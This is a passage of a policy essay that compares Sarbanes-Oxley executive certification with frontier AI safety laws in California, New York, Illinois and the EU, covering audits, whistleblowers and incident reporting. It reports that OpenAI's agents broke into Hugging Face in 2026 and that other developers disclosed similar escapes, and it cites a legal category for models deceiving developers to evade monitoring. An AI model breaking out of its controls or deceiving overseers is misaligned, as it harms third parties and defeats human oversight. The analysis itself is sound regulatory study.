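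An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the act was willful. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer can also lose a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if they took no part in the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although regulators had not accused him of any role in the company's fraud.

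The Act also requires managers to assess the company's internal controls every year. These are procedures for catching errors and fraud, such as a rule that nobody can approve their own expenses. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Many chief executives now ask the managers below them to sign similar certificates. This gives those managers a reason to report doubts upward, which might reduce the structural secrecy that Vaughan described.

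Criminal penalties have proved difficult to use because it is hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. A jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to adjust their profits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But companies also began to change the business itself more often to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those methods are legal and harder for an auditor to fault, though they can cost shareholders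 more. Other events around the time of the Act, including the accounting scandals, may have contributed to the shift.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) makes a cleaner comparison, because small companies were at first exempt from the rules on internal controls. Companies just above the size limit reported their profits more cautiously than those just below it, but they also paid much higher audit fees, and on balance the rules reduced their market value.

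Reports on internal controls have worked less well as warnings. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time, and that share fell over the years. A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu found no evidence that companies were more likely to be punished for failing to report weaknesses. If anything, companies that had reported them fared worse, so a manager who knew this would have little reason to look for problems.

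The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports, and they can be fined or imprisoned for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI company's chief executive and head of safety could similarly sign each system card, certifying that it includes every planned test, that the tested model is the one on sale, and that they have told the board about any objection from the testers. The staff who ran each test would sign for their own part.

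Executives should not have to certify that the model is safe. Accountants have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, so a court can decide that a figure was false. No comparable standard exists for an acceptable risk of catastrophe, and while capability thresholds remain so loosely worded, an executive could sign almost any judgment about them without much fear. Certificates about facts leave less room for this. But if a certificate covers only what the signer knows, executives have a reason not to ask questions, so the law could require them to ask the testers for their doubts in writing and give the replies to the board.

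## Which of these features frontier AI rules contain

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, and none of them requires an executive to sign a system card or explain in writing why the company went ahead with a release. The European Union asks for an explanation, but companies give it to officials, and the public may see only a summary. The state laws in particular focus more on making companies write documents than on checking whether anyone acts on them.

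### The four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was enacted in July 2026. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and much of their wording is identical. Their main duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those that have begun or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

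The EU's AI Act covers models trained with as little as a tenth of that computing power. Its code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta hasn't, so it has to show by other means that it complies, as Kodama and Chen explain.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audit from January 2028 | Code from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
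| Report on a new model | Public, by release day | Public, by release day | Public, by release day | To the European AI Office, with a public summary if the risk calls for one |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| After a material change | New text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog saying how and why |
| Outside assessor | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside testing of most new models |
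| Who can demand evidence | The attorney general, under general powers | Same, and a new office can make rules | The auditor; officials get a redacted report | The Commission |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff protected | Risk staff | No provision | Risk staff | Anyone who informs the authorities about severe risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

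The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, in California. The three state laws apply their penalties only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

### What readers and decision-makers get

Illinois will require developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to collect results from several companies. But each company will still choose its own tests, so the results won't be comparable the way restaurant grades are.

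Readers will learn even less about incidents. Reports to the three states are confidential, and officials may publish only anonymized, combined figures. By contrast, the mine owners whose safety improved had to report under their own names. Keeping some details secret makes sense because they could help an attacker, but a count of incidents for each company would reveal very little.

All three state laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, but they don't require a record of the options it considered or of who decided. The EU's code goes further and requires a company to explain in its report on each new model why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would make that justification fail, and how it decided to proceed. This is fairly close to the record of decision that American agencies write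 after an environmental review. The requirement could matter a good deal if officials read these justifications critically, though the company doesn't need their approval before release.

California and Illinois have one provision that could bring bad news to a company's leaders. Large developers must let risk staff raise concerns anonymously and share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. This is a modest remedy for structural secrecy, and it depends on staff using it.

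### Who can check the documents

In California and New York, negotiations preserved companies' duty to publish but removed the strongest means of checking what they publish. On outside evaluation, both states only require a company to say how far evaluators were involved. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped this after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill would also have let the attorney general read each company's unredacted safety protocol.

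The final version of New York's RAISE Act puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. The act's sections on publication and reporting don't give the office a right to see unredacted frameworks. But the office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be able to ask for more.

A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement doesn't amount to a licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty as $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file.

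Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still get them.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general gets only the redacted copy.

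Illinois's arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, particularly when there are so few developers to audit. Gujarat made factories change auditors every three years. Illinois has no such rule and doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

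The audit could still catch a company that skips its promised tests, because the auditor will see records that outsiders can't. The audit will help less with tests that measure the wrong thing, like the weak biology exam.

The EU's code asks companies to have qualified outsiders test each new model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. It recommends giving the testers at least 20 working days. The company chooses these testers too. But the Commission can request information and access to test a model itself. If it does so often enough, this could serve the same purpose as the surprise rechecks in Gujarat.

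### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois copied most of this but left out the rule on evidence. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, although the state's general employment law may protect some of them.

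In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk would probably not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because an older California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. Kodama and Chen point out that this includes a company's breach of its own published safety policy.

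The engineer has less protection when something looks dangerous but breaks no rule. A vague framework makes this more likely because it contains fewer clear promises for the company to break.

The EU's code forbids retaliation against people who give the authorities information about severe risks. It also asks companies to keep their risk staff independent and to reward them for estimating risk correctly. This second provision addresses the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic, but outsiders would find it hard to verify whether companies follow it.

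### Why self-written rules reward vague promises

The state laws penalize a company for breaking its own framework but set few requirements for what the framework must promise. Suppose one company promises to give outside testers 20 working days with every model before release, and another promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate". If both give the testers five days, the first has broken the law but the second probably hasn't. The first company can avoid another violation by adopting the second's vaguer wording.

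The risk grows with the number of precise promises. If a company makes 30 of them, and each has an independent 2% chance of being broken in a year despite honest effort, the chance of breaking at least one is 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰).

A $1 million fine wouldn't trouble these companies much, so they probably worry more about the lawsuit and the bad publicity. Higher fines alone could make the vagueness worse, because they would make precise promises riskier but not vague ones. Legislators would also have to set a minimum for what a framework contains.

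The existing laws do this only weakly. A framework must address ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but a company might comply by writing a bland paragraph on each. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one, and its new office could issue rules on how much detail is enough.

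Companies have some reason to be precise, because customers, employees and reviewers may think better of them for it. But they can get this benefit from a second, voluntary document, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### Explaining a change without listing it

All three state laws require companies to justify a material change to a framework, but not to list the changes. A company could rewrite 40 commitments and explain that it had updated the framework to reflect lessons from recent testing, and that might well count as a justification. Zhu proposes a duty to list every change, which would take only another clause or two, but New York and Illinois repeated California's wording.

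The published framework can also be out of date when a model is released. Suppose a company raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March that exceeds the old threshold, and publishes the revised framework on 30 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but anyone who checked the model against the published framework at release would have used the old threshold. The laws don't make clear which version binds the company in the meantime.

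### The argument for flexible rules

The usual objection to detailed rules is that they would soon be obsolete. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, also argues that flexible rules suit a fast-moving technology.

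This is a strong argument against writing particular tests or thresholds into law, as Wijen's work on sustainability standards also suggests, but a much weaker one against strict rules on records. A duty to list every changed commitment, or to record when the test results reached the person who approved the release, wouldn't go out of date with the next model. The successful reforms in Gujarat similarly changed the auditing without changing the pollution limits. Legislators could let companies choose their own tests and still set strict rules for documenting them.

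Rules can also change faster than laws. New York's new office can write rules itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Why the July hack did not count

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

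- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

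The hack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three don't apply. The fourth is less clear. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they exploited a security vulnerability, which isn't necessarily deception. For it to apply, the state would also have had to conclude that the episode materially raised catastrophic risk.

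These definitions leave out events that a government would presumably want to know about. If spies copied a model's weights, for example, SB 53 would generally not require a report until somebody was hurt.

OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either. Large developers also send California confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company might mention an escape in these summaries, but they cover risk assessments, not incidents as such.

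New York and Illinois copied the same four definitions. They cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but the shorter deadline doesn't affect incidents that companies don't have to report. The EU's code is broader, since it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the rules didn't cover a similar escape during internal testing.

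### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

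This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, and moving the duty back to training and testing is a clear improvement. But it would not cover an agent that broke into its own developer's research systems and went no further, which could be an early sign of the same problem. Monitoring would help the public only if the company had to report what it found.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors. He saw no contradiction in thinking that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than start-ups. California could reduce this problem by applying the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it already does with most of SB 53.

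Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### What the Carnegie report recommends

A November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace offers advice on implementing SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They defend this approach as a way to learn about the risks before committing to stricter rules that might be wrong.

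They recommend that California build up the organizations that can evaluate models and assess companies, and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance much faster. The state still has to settle practical questions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

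The first two recommendations address real gaps. SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies and provides very little verification, since no official has a routine duty to check what a company did against its framework. More evaluators would help only if the state could send them into companies or require companies to admit them. Better incident reporting would require new definitions as well as better handling of reports.

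The contributors' later careers also show how small the pool of qualified people is. One writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Ball advised the project before he moved to OpenAI.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The lawsuit its attorney general filed against OpenAI in November relies on other state laws. New York's law and the main duties under Illinois's law had not yet taken effect. The European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models only since August.

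*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The first year fits that prediction fairly well, since the Midas Project, not a regulator, made the main public accusations that OpenAI had broken its framework.

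The federal government may make state enforcement harder. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration has asked Congress to override those laws, CSIS reports.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from protected employees. These will be the state's first official figures, but a low number of incidents would be hard to interpret because it would not include the hack of Hugging Face.
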